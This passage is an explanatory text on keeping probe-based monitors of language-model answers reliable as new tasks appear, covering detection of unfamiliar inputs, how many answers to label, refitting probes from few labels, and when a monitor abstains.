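Once the monitor is in use, the developer needs to notice when users bring a new kind of task. Because activations cluster by task, a program can catch some new tasks, but not all, by flagging inputs that lie far from every known cluster. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs on image models with five kinds of shift and found that they often missed some kinds. With language models, the ice-rink prompt would be a hard case for a detector because it looks like trivia but has a word limit. The developer should include the detector in the leave-one-family-out test and read a sample of recent requests from time to time.

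The next step is to label a sample of answers from the new task. The sample must include answers that the monitor did not flag, because its misses are among them. A hundred random answers with a 20% failure rate contain about 20 failures. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is then about 0.07, so the sample can distinguish a good monitor from a useless one but not an AUROC of 0.60 from one of 0.65. Rare failures require much more labelling. If 5% of answers fail, a developer has to label about 1,180 of them to find 59 failures.

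Refitting a probe can take few labels. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) trained detectors on 50 labelled answers from a new dataset. Their average AUROC was 0.77 over six datasets of hallucinations, and 0.86 for judging single reasoning steps in seven areas of mathematics. Adding detectors from other datasets, with more weight for those that worked on held-out answers from the new dataset, raised the averages to 0.82 and 0.90. The benefit shrank as the number of new labels grew. The seven areas of mathematics all belong to one task family, so detectors from a different family may help less.

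Larger detectors need more labelled examples. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a text classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.01 with 2,100 labelled examples and 0.70 with 5,300. A developer with 50 or 100 labels should therefore start with a linear probe.

The next step depends on the labelled sample. The developer should set some of it aside, so as not to test a monitor on the answers used to refit it.

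| Result on the sample | Response |
|---|---|
| The old monitor ranks answers well but flags too many or too few | Set a new threshold |
| The old monitor ranks badly, but a probe trained on the new labels ranks well | Switch to the new probe and calibrate it |
| No monitor ranks answers well | Use an exact checker if the task allows one, or send answers to a person |
| The sample has too few failures or successes to tell | Abstain and keep labelling |

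When a monitor abstains, it gives no verdict and the developer treats the answers as unchecked. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, too few to support even a 10% limit on false alarms, so the monitor abstained. It therefore raised no false alarms, but Gao did not count that as a success.
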